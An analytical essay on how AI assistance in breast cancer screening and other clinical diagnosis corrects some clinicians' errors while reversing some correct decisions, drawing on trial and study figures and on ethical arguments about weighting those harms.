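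So a hospital that orders its staff to obey an algorithm may attract more blame when the algorithm is wrong, even though an individual doctor attracts more blame for rejecting it when it is right. A hospital might reduce its own exposure by declaring that staff are free to disagree, while leaving them to bear the consequences if they do. UC Davis told the newspaper that its nurses could use their own judgement, but Beebe had understood the rules differently. How free staff really are depends on what they have been told and on how the hospital treats a nurse who overrides an alert in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

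Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for compensating patients without proof of fault, though they do not claim to settle that debate. New Zealand pays patients for unexpected treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence, and Sweden and Denmark also have no-fault systems. Such a scheme would give doctors less reason to choose the answer that is easier to defend in court. Critics usually object that it would cost more, because more patients would qualify for payment, and that careless staff would have less to fear. A no-fault scheme would also have done little for Beebe, who was worried that her employer would discipline her.

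## AI as one of the readers in breast screening

When two readers assess each breast screen, neither alone decides who is called back for tests. If one reader is an AI, its incorrect reading can therefore override a radiologist's correct one, even if she never changes her mind.

### Double reading and arbitration

The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years, and the national guidance *Breast screening* requires two people to read each one. The process has five steps:

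1. The first reader examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests.
2. The second reader does the same, often with the first reader's opinion in view.
3. If neither wants a recall, the woman gets a normal result and waits for her next invitation.
4. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides.
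5. If both want a recall, some centres call the woman back at once, while others send her case to arbitration too.

Arbitration spares many healthy women a needless recall, but it sometimes cancels a correct one. The Royal College of Radiologists' audit guide, *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, states that about 10% of the cancers found each year are expected to be picked up by only one of the two readers. If a centre's figure is far from that, the guide suggests checking whether arbitration is sending too many women with cancer back to routine screening.

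Now suppose that an AI takes the second reader's place and wrongly clears a woman who has cancer. What happens to her depends on what each human would have decided:

| First reader | Second reader, if human | Outcome with two humans | Outcome with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Recall | Recall, or arbitration with both readers in favour | Arbitration, with the readers split |
| Recall | No recall | Arbitration | Arbitration |
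| No recall | Recall | Arbitration | Normal result and no further review |

If the arbiters cancel the first reader's correct recall, that is a harmful reversal. The AI's role is clearest when a second human reader would have agreed with the first, because the AI then created the dispute. In the bottom row there is no reversal, because the only human still in the process was wrong. The woman still suffers counterfactual harm, because the reader the AI replaced would have flagged her cancer.

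### Correct human recalls that arbiters cancelled

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this replacement on stored mammograms, mostly taken in 2016, from 45,602 women at two London centres. In the human arm, they used both readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of an AI made by Google, which employs several of the researchers. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms, without affecting anyone's care.

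Sensitivity was 48.0% with two humans and 49.2% with the AI, and specificity was 96.5% and 96.8%. Both results met the researchers' test of non-inferiority, meaning that the AI arm was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, here five percentage points. The sensitivities look low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. These included interval cancers, which come to light between screenings after a normal result, and cancers found at the next screening. The published percentages convert into these numbers of women:

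| When the cancer came to light | All cancers | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled after arbitration | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

A cancer was "flagged" if at least one of the two readers wanted a recall. In the AI arm, arbiters decided against recall for 117 flagged cancers (473 − 356). Warren and colleagues report that the AI had recalled 93 of those women. The first human reader must have correctly recalled the other 24, and the AI must have cleared them, before the arbiters sided with the AI. These harmful reversals occurred about once for every 1,900 women screened.

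A second human reader would have helped in only some of the 24 cases. The original screening process also missed 13 of the cancers, which came to light later, even though the first reader had been suspicious. It found the other 11, which the AI arm missed at arbitration. In three more women whose cancers the original process had found, neither the first reader nor the AI flagged anything, so their cases did not go to arbitration.

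The AI also sent many more cases to arbitration. The number rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that arbitrates every recall. Human second readers may disagree less because they can see the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that this influences them, especially when the first reader is more experienced. The AI never sees that opinion. Its independence helps catch mistakes, but it also means that more correct recalls are disputed and have to be upheld at arbitration.

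### A reference standard that depends on past readers

Human readers found the 352 cancers in the top row during the original screening, so on these the AI arm could match the human arm but never beat it. The original process missed the other 371, which left the AI plenty of room to do better. Counting only cancers found at screening would therefore favour the humans, and counting only later cancers would favour the AI. Warren and colleagues counted both, which is much fairer.

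Some of the bias remains, because only women whom the human readers recalled had further tests at the time. If the AI flagged a slow-growing cancer that the human readers had missed, and the cancer took four years to appear, the study would count the AI's recall as a false alarm. If a human reader had recalled the same woman, a biopsy would probably have confirmed the cancer.

The researchers removed another source of bias by arbitrating the human arm again. If they had used the original final decisions, the human arm would have kept all 352 cancers and the AI arm would have lost 27. With a new pair of arbiters, the human arm lost 26, or about one in 14 of the cancers that the original process had caught, even though the arbiters could see the original readers' opinions. They worked from transcribed notes, some of which didn't show where the original reader had seen something suspicious,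 and they knew their decisions wouldn't affect patients, so arbiters in a clinic may do better. But arbitration is clearly inconsistent, and much of the loss in the AI arm could have happened with any second reader.

### Correct AI recalls that arbiters cancelled

The arbiters' rejection of 93 correct AI recalls is the opposite error from a harmful reversal by the AI. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 came to light at the next screening. (The first reader may have wanted a recall in some of these cases too, since one centre sent agreed recalls to arbitration.)

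The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas, so the researchers could check whether it had recommended recalling each woman because of the right area. They knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had boxed only the cancer in 24 women, the cancer and other areas in 20, and one cancer but not another in four. In the remaining 36, every box was in the wrong place. An arbiter who saw healthy tissue inside those boxes was right about the marked areas, even though the woman had cancer or would soon develop it, so it would be unfair to call all 93 decisions failures to follow good advice.

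Earlier mammograms probably misled the arbiters in other cases. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one on file, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. An area that hasn't changed in three years looks harmless, and the arbiters may have discounted the AI's result because the AI doesn't examine earlier images. They also had good reason to be sceptical of the AI in general. Among the cases that went to arbitration, it had recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbiters correctly cancelled 2,307 of those recalls.

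It isn't obvious that the arbiters trusted the AI less than they would have trusted a lone human reader. Among the cancers that the original screening had missed, the AI flagged about 105, and the arbiters rejected 80. The first reader alone flagged about 19, and they rejected 13. Those proportions are similar, given how small the second group is.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with real patients, provides stronger evidence of distrust. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and a consensus discussion decided whom to recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the group flagged by one radiologist. The radiologists evidently needed much more convincing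 signs to act on the AI's opinion alone. The trial had not yet reported how many of the women they didn't recall later developed cancer, so it is unclear whether they missed many cancers as a result.

### Cancers that only the second reader had caught

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied the same AI in 115,973 women at five UK screening services, including the two centres used by Warren and colleagues. They simulated replacing the second reader with the AI and counted the cancers that each pair of readers would have flagged. The human and AI together missed 40 cancers that two humans had detected. Of these, 35 were high risk, meaning they were either invasive or high-grade but had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The human and AI together also detected 231 cancers that two humans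 had missed, 215 of them high risk.

If the first reader had flagged any of these 40 cancers, it would have counted as detected in both versions. Only the second reader can have caught them, as in the bottom row of the table of outcomes. They are cases of counterfactual harm rather than harmful reversals, and a hospital using the AI would have no record of a disagreement to investigate.

The 231 gains outnumber the 40 losses by almost six to one, but Kelly and colleagues counted both before arbitration. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI arm was ahead of the human arm by 70 cancers before arbitration (473 to 403) but by only nine afterwards (356 to 347), a difference small enough to be chance. If arbitration removed the same proportion of the net gain of 191 across all five services, about 25 extra cancers would remain. That is only a rough guide, since three of the services were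 not in the arbitration study, but the final gain would almost certainly be much smaller than 191. Arbitration could not recover any of the 40 losses, because a case that neither reader flags never reaches it. Some of those 40 women might not have been recalled with two human readers either, if the arbiters had rejected the second reader's opinion.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI on 9,266 new cases in 2023 and 2024. Readers did not see its output, so this prospective part of the study cannot show how the AI affects decisions. The researchers had set the AI's recall threshold using mammograms from about eight years earlier. On the new cases, that threshold led the AI to flag 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers then adjusted the threshold so that the AI flagged fewer women. Such a change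 reduces false alarms, but it also makes the AI contradict more of the first reader's recalls, including correct ones. The 40 losses and 231 gains therefore apply only to the thresholds in the simulation.

### When the AI reads first

A programme can also have the AI read first and let a human make the final decision. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tried this in an experiment with 220 women, reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each woman, they saw boxes drawn either by a commercial AI or by one of five other radiologists, then accepted the boxes, rejected them or added their own. There was no arbitration. The researchers randomised who read first and whether the second reader was told who it was.

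| Results by breast | After a human first reader | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came from the AI's false alarms. On its own, the AI had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. The second readers corrected many of these mistakes but left many others. They removed the AI's box from 63% of large harmless calcium deposits but from only 21% of harmless masses, which look more like cancer.

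The second readers do not seem to have deferred to the AI more than to a colleague. Once the researchers took account of whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Second readers were also more careful when they were told whether the AI or a colleague had read first. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. The AI still made the final result worse, because the extra scrutiny did not make up for its extra mistakes.

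The scrutiny also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct AI flags for cancer, whereas they never dismissed a correct flag from a human. Each arm contained roughly 184 readings of a breast with cancer, so the sensitivities correspond to about 27 missed cancers after the AI and 17 after a human. The 13 dismissals more than account for this difference of about 10.

None of these rates should be expected in a screening programme. Of the 220 women, 85 (39%) had cancer, whereas a typical screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Readers who keep seeing cancers become more likely to suspect another. Even after Sossavi and colleagues adjusted the results to a realistic number of cancers, readers would have recalled 16.8% of women after a human first reading and 20.8% after an AI first reading, compared with about 4% in the London study. The radiologists also had no earlier mammograms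 for comparison. The comparison between the two arms is more reliable than either figure because readers faced the same unusual conditions in both, but it applies only to one AI at one threshold.

Nor can the experiment count harmful reversals, because the second readers saw the boxes from the start.

### When the AI can only add a recall

In every design so far except ScreenTrustCAD, an AI's wrong "normal" can contribute to a woman with cancer not being recalled. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland whose design prevented this. Two humans read every mammogram, a third settled disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's result. If they decided to recall a woman, she was recalled regardless of that result. If they decided against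 recall but the AI had flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it.

The AI triggered 1,345 of these extra reviews, which led to 55 recalls and found 11 more cancers in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found. Arbiters had already considered four of those 11 women and decided not to recall them before the AI flagged them.

Under this arrangement, the AI could not cancel a correct recall, but it could cause a recall that human readers had correctly decided against. This happened to 44 women who turned out not to have cancer. By the definition, the AI's advice therefore led to 44 harmful reversals and 11 beneficial ones. The result seems worse overall only if a needless recall counts as much as a missed cancer.

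The senior readers may also have rejected some correct AI flags. They spent under 30 seconds on 848 of the 1,345 reviews and recalled only seven of the women, three of whom had cancer. They often had a good reason to be quick, such as an earlier mammogram showing the same harmless feature. But GEMINI does not yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women they did not recall will develop an interval cancer.

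These live results affected real patients, but the study's headline result combines them with a simulation. De Vries and colleagues calculated that their preferred workflow would find 10.4% more cancers while reducing human readings by up to 31%. The extra cancers are the 11 that the senior readers actually found. The reduction in readings comes from a hypothetical rule that drops the second human reader whenever the first reader and the AI agree that a woman is healthy.

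That rule removes the safeguard of an AI that can only add recalls, because a cancer that only the second reader would have caught could now be missed. In the simulation, the preferred workflow lost none of the 106 cancers found by routine reading. This is encouraging, but a rule that lost 2% of cancers in the long run would still lose none out of 106 about 12% of the time. Another simulated workflow missed one cancer. It used the AI as second reader whenever the AI agreed with the first reader, whether on a recall or a normal result. The simulations assume that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that no colleague would check her normal results.

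### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, provides the best evidence on what happens to women when AI takes over some of the reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women screened in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. Radiologists alone decided whether to recall a woman.

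| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these are the cancers that screening failed to catch. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but it met its preset standard of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), although these comparisons are only descriptive. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase.

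This result is reassuring about the overall effect of replacing many second readings, and it comes from real screening decisions rather than a simulation. But like any comparison of separate groups, it shows only the net result. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the AI and 93 without. That difference could mean the AI prevented 11 and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 29.

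Individual reversals are even harder to find because most women in the AI group had their mammograms read by only one person, who could use the AI's marks. The trial has no unaided reading to compare with that reader's decision.

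## Whether the benefits outweigh the reversals

The MASAI trial could not show whether the AI caused some interval cancers while preventing others. Many people would reply that this hardly matters if it prevented more than it caused. That reply depends on four premises:

1. Assistance corrects more errors than it causes.
2. A harmful reversal counts no more than a beneficial one.
3. No available arrangement would keep the corrections and cause fewer harmful reversals.
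4. The harmful reversals fall across patients in an acceptable way.

A hospital could be wrong to use software even if it makes doctors more accurate. For instance, there might be a safer way to use it at no extra cost, or the harmful reversals might all happen to the same group of patients.

### Whether corrections outnumber harmful reversals

When assistance raises accuracy, it corrects more errors than it causes, and good evidence suggests that it usually does raise accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some numbers may be wrong. But their conventional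 meta-analysis from 2024, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar gain of 0.64.

Vaccaro and colleagues found a large gain where the AI alone was better than the person alone, but not where the person was better. A hospital therefore can't assume that a mediocre program will help excellent specialists.

Clinical studies that record a clinician's first answer show corrections and reversals separately. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven such studies. In an eighth, *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed disease of the larynx (voice box) before and after reading a card with an AI's assessment. The table also includes the totals from the CORA study.

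| Task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings | 72 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Dermatology questions (CORA) | 110 | 23 | 4.8 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 380 | 128 | 3.0 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 187 | 71 | 2.6 |
| Laryngeal disease | 99 | 43 | 2.3 |
| Spinal X-rays | 48 | 21 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 1,072 | 713 | 1.5 |
| Knee MRI | 47 | 32 | 1.5 |
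| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 226 | 156 | 1.4 |

Corrections outnumber harmful reversals in every study, but sometimes only narrowly. The counts include changes that clinicians made when the AI's advice matched their first answer, and the advice probably didn't cause those changes. Without them, the ratio of corrections to harmful reversals rises to 7.6 for spinal X-rays and falls to 1.2 for ulcerative colitis. Five of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues collected used a simulated AI, so their ratios depend on how accurate the researchers made it. The other two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used real systems.

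Showing that patients end up healthier is harder. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled and mortality did not change. This is encouraging for efficiency but gives no sign that the corrections saved lives.

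The ratio can also change as clinicians get used to the software. These radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have stopped rejecting good advice, started accepting bad advice, or both. Later scans don't show which. After a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no embolism. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved the clot by then.

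### When the clinician and the machine disagree

Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 85% of cases and a machine in 92%, and their errors are independent. Their answers then combine as follows:

- both right: 0.85 × 0.92 = 78.2%
- clinician right, machine wrong: 0.85 × 0.08 = 6.8%
- clinician wrong, machine right: 0.15 × 0.92 = 13.8%
- both wrong: 0.15 × 0.08 = 1.2%

The clinician and the machine disagree in 20.6% of cases, and the clinician is right in 33% of those (6.8/20.6). If she can't tell when she is right, she does best to defer every time. Her accuracy then rises from 85% to 92%, but 6.8% of all cases, or about one patient in 15, go from right to wrong. If she could spot half of the machine's errors in these disagreements without rejecting any good advice, her accuracy would reach 95.4%.

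Clinicians' errors and the AI's usually overlap, though, as they did in the melanoma and CORA studies. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that physicians were much less accurate, and agreed with each other less, on skin images that AI models had misclassified. In six of the seven studies in Campagner and colleagues' counts, the clinician's first answer and the AI's were both wrong more often than expected if their errors were independent, and more than twice as often for small-bowel inflammation and colorectal lesions. In the spinal X-ray study, they were both wrong about as often as expected.

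The next table keeps the 85% and 92% and changes only how often both are wrong. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if someone settled every disagreement correctly.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Clinician right when they disagree | Right to wrong if she always defers | Wrong to right if she always defers | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (independent) | 20.6% | 33% | 6.8% | 13.8% | 98.8% |
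| 4% | 15% | 27% | 4% | 11% | 96% |
| 6% | 11% | 18% | 2% | 9% | 94% |
| 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 92% |

Deferring to the machine always gains seven percentage points. As more of the clinician's errors overlap with the machine's, deferring causes fewer harmful reversals, which makes it easier to defend. But the clinician also has less to contribute, and more patients receive a wrong answer that she and the machine agree on. In the bottom row, she never loses a right answer by deferring, and consulting her could not improve on the machine's answers.

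### How much more a harmful reversal can count

Let *b* be the number of beneficial reversals and *h* the number of harmful ones, and let each harmful reversal count *w* times as much as a beneficial one. Assistance is worthwhile when *b* is greater than *wh*, so the break-even weight is *b*/*h*, the ratio given in the table of studies. CORA's 110 beneficial and 23 harmful reversals give a break-even weight of about 4.8. Anyone who thinks a harmful reversal is five times as bad as a beneficial one is good should therefore reject CORA, even though it raised accuracy by 11.8 points.

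The break-even weights are uncertain. Sampling error alone would put CORA's between about 3.1 and 7.5, if each change of answer were independent of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the laryngeal study's weight is 1.2 to 5.3.

*Russian roulette* (2024) expresses "first, do no harm" as a rule that counts a life lost through treatment twice as heavily as a life saved by it. At that weight, CORA passes easily and the laryngeal card passes narrowly, but the assistance for knee MRI, colorectal lesions and ulcerative colitis fails. The colorectal and colitis assistance failed this fairly modest safety test even though the clinicians' final answers were more accurate than either their own first answers or the AI's, which is better than most pairs of clinician and machine do.

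The weight also affects how closely clinicians should follow the machine. If CORA's physicians had always deferred to it, they would have had 171 beneficial reversals and 48 harmful ones, which is 61 and 25 more than they actually had. On these figures, always deferring is best if *w* is below 2.4, letting physicians choose is best between 2.4 and 4.8, and working without CORA is best above 4.8. People who agree on all the facts could recommend any of these three policies, depending on the weight they choose.

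### Missed disease and false alarms

These weights ignore the difference between a missed cancer and a needless biopsy. Decision curve analysis, which dates from 2006, takes it into account. It starts from a threshold *p*ₜ, the risk of disease at which a doctor would just be willing to act. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a doctor who thinks that missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure. She should operate if the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The net benefit of a test or program for *n* patients is:

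net benefit = true positives/*n* − false positives/*n* × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

At a threshold of 20% the last fraction is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one detected cancer. Thresholds vary among doctors and patients, so a decision curve shows net benefit over a range of them. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compared 32 measures and put net benefit with decision curve analysis among the few that researchers should always report.

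In the laryngeal study, 128 of the 800 assessments concerned people with precancerous or malignant lesions. Clinicians caught 69 of these before seeing the card and 96 afterwards, while their false alarms rose from 63 to 80. They caught 27 more lesions at the cost of 17 more false alarms, which almost anyone would accept. But 16% of the assessments involved such a lesion. If only 1% of people had one, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would find about 21 more lesions in 10,000 people and cause about 250 more false alarms. The card would then be worthwhile only if a missed lesion were at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. (The fall in specificity could be chance, in which case the trade is better than this.)

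The benefits don't need to be weighed against the reversals when sensitivity and specificity both improve. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% with AI, and specificity from 82% to 87%. The overall difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that doctors can usually improve both.

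Net benefit counts only the final errors, and ignores whether the clinician was right at first. To include the extra weight *w* as well, let *b*₁ and *h*₁ be the beneficial and harmful reversals among patients with the disease, and *b*₀ and *h*₀ those among patients without it, each as a share of all patients:

change in net benefit = (*b*₁ − *w* × *h*₁) + (*b*₀ − *w* × *h*₀) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

When *w* is 1, this is the ordinary change in net benefit. GEMINI's extra reviews found 11 more cancers and recalled 44 women needlessly. If *w* is 1, the reviews were worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than four times as bad as a needless recall. If *w* is 2, it must be more than eight times as bad.

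### The case for extra weight

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) introduces the idea of extra weight with Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1976 version of the trolley problem. Edward is driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. If he does nothing, it will kill five people on the track ahead, and if he turns onto a side track, it will kill one person there. If killing is worse than letting die, the one death might count for more than each of the five. The paper finds the same idea in "first, do no harm", which it takes to mean that killing a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than failing to save one who needed treatment.

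Installing decision support software is like turning the trolley away from five people and toward one. The one is the patient who loses a correct diagnosis, and the five are patients whose doctors would otherwise have been wrong. Many people who accept the distinction between killing and letting die still think it is permissible to turn the trolley, so the distinction alone doesn't show that one lost correct diagnosis should count as much as five corrected errors.

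The patient's own complaint may be more persuasive. Her doctor had made the correct diagnosis and was about to give her the right treatment when the hospital's software intervened. A patient whose doctor was wrong from the start has also suffered a terrible loss, but the hospital did not take a correct diagnosis away from him. Most patients have never agreed to the risk that software will lead their doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

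Ben-Michael and colleagues tested how giving extra weight to harms affects a real decision, whether to use right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The rules for choosing patients varied substantially with the weight and with the policy used for comparison. Their formula also subtracts the burden of using a treatment, whether or not it helps. For decision support, that burden might be the minutes a doctor spends reading advice that changes nothing, and including it would lower every break-even weight.

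### The case against extra weight

When wrong answers can be fatal, giving extra weight to harmful reversals leads to more deaths. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) write in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that if policymakers give extra weight to the deaths a treatment causes, then in general "more people will die". A hospital that rejected CORA because it gave harmful reversals a weight of five would give up 87 right answers in every 736 decisions, and the patients affected would be just as ill as the ones it protected.

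Someone who gives reversals extra weight can reply that deaths differ morally, so the total number isn't all that matters. Sarvet and Stensrud, who don't recommend either approach, point out that nobody can normally observe which patients a treatment harmed and which it saved, so no one could check whether a policy based on that distinction had worked. This objection is weaker for decision support than for drugs, at least where doctors record an answer before seeing the advice.

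Giving extra weight to harmful reversals also looks odd in the case of a single patient. Suppose the doctor and the machine disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis. If a harmful reversal counts four times as much as a beneficial one, the doctor should keep her own answer whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. At 30%, she would be acting on a diagnosis that is probably wrong to avoid overturning a correct one, when the patient would surely prefer the more likely answer.

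The effect of the weight also depends on which arrangement counts as the starting point. At a weight of five, a hospital without CORA should not install it. But a hospital that already has CORA should keep it, because removing it would turn 110 right answers into wrong ones and only 23 wrong answers into right ones. The rule therefore favors whatever each hospital is already doing. Always using the unaided doctor as the starting point would avoid this, but that becomes hard to justify once working with software is the standard of care.

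"First, do no harm" does not settle the matter either. Sarvet and Stensrud cite the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that the duty also covers imposing risks of harm, and that a doctor breaches it by falling below a standard of due care. Many accepted treatments injure some of the people who take them. A doctor who chooses a treatment that does as well on average as the alternative has met that standard, even if some patients would have done better with the alternative. On this reading, the duty is to choose well on the evidence available beforehand, without giving special weight to patients who turn out to be unlucky.

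The software may also improve each patient's prospects before anyone knows who will lose by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which the adjusted chance that a physician's top three diagnoses included the right one was 62.3% without AI and 74.6% with it. That is one more correct list for about every eight consultations, although the confidence interval runs from about four to 37. A patient who knew only these figures would choose the physician with the AI, and would find it strange if the hospital refused because she might be one of the patients who lose by it.

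These arguments make equal weight the better starting point when the consequences for patients are equal. Often they won't be, for instance if a misled doctor's extra confidence delays discovery of the mistake. That is a good reason to count the reversal more heavily, but the extra weight then comes from the delay, which researchers can measure.

The size of each loss also matters because counting only how many patients gain or lose can give a hospital circular preferences, with every option ranking below another. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* using three hypothetical ways to manage latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

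| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die (1); the rest keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); half are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3); the rest are cured without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they hurt compared with no treatment. The same is true of switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that compared each software update only with the previous version could likewise approve every update and end up with software that is worse for most patients than none. All three treatment options have an average rank of 3.5, so comparing averages avoids this circular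 result. It also can't arise when every answer is either right or wrong, because a switch that helps at least as many patients as it hurts can't lower accuracy.

### Whether another arrangement would lose fewer right answers

Due care also means avoiding unnecessary risks. Even if 110 corrections outweigh 23 harmful reversals, a hospital cannot justify the 23 if it could have achieved the same corrections with only ten reversals.

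Letting the AI decide everything is the simplest alternative, and often the most accurate. In the 171 results where Vaccaro and colleagues could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) splits the results of their 2024 meta-analysis by which partner was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

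Campagner and colleagues prove a condition that helps to explain this. Suppose the clinician never changes an answer when she and the machine agree. Her final answers can then be more accurate than both her initial answers and the machine's only if she is right more often than wrong when she overrules the machine, and the machine is right more often than wrong when she gives way to it. In four of the seven studies, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. With the heart tracings, for example, they were right 71 times and wrong 102 times. Always following the machine would have corrected those 102 errors and lost those 71 right answers, so the clinicians would have been more accurate but would have had more harmful reversals. They would have gained only 1.4 extra corrections for each extra loss, compared with the 6.0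 corrections per loss they achieved by choosing for themselves.

A similar trade appears when a second person settles disagreements. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a human and an AI judge each case separately and a second human, who sees no advice, breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, four of them medical, the procedure was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points on average. But the second human rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of these disagreements, while people who received advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in disagreements that made up 21% of all cases and wrong in disagreements that made up 13%, which gives roughly these results per 100 cases:

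| Arrangement | AI's correction prevails | AI's error prevails |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises one human | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| A second human breaks ties | 14.9 | 6.9 |

The tiebreaker adds 7.8 corrections and 4.3 harmful reversals. Ordinary advice is therefore preferable, despite its lower accuracy, if a harmful reversal counts more than about 1.8 times as much as a correction. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

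Other changes seem to sacrifice less of the benefit. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who used conventional resources with clinicians who consulted an AI either before or after forming their own view. Scores were 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when it came second. The difference between the two orders was not significant, so hospitals might be able to have clinicians record their own judgement first without losing much of the gain, though the trial was too imprecise to rule out some loss.

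Training with the AI may bring more corrections without making clinicians noticeably easier to mislead. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, asked medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who worked without AI were 68% accurate, those who had it only while making diagnoses were 75% accurate, and those who had also trained with it were 81% accurate. The last group rejected correct AI advice 16% of the time, compared with 23% for novices who had not trained with it, but the two groups rejected wrong advice about equally often (65% and 67%). So a hospital that installs the software without this training cannot assume that the reversals were necessary to get the corrections.

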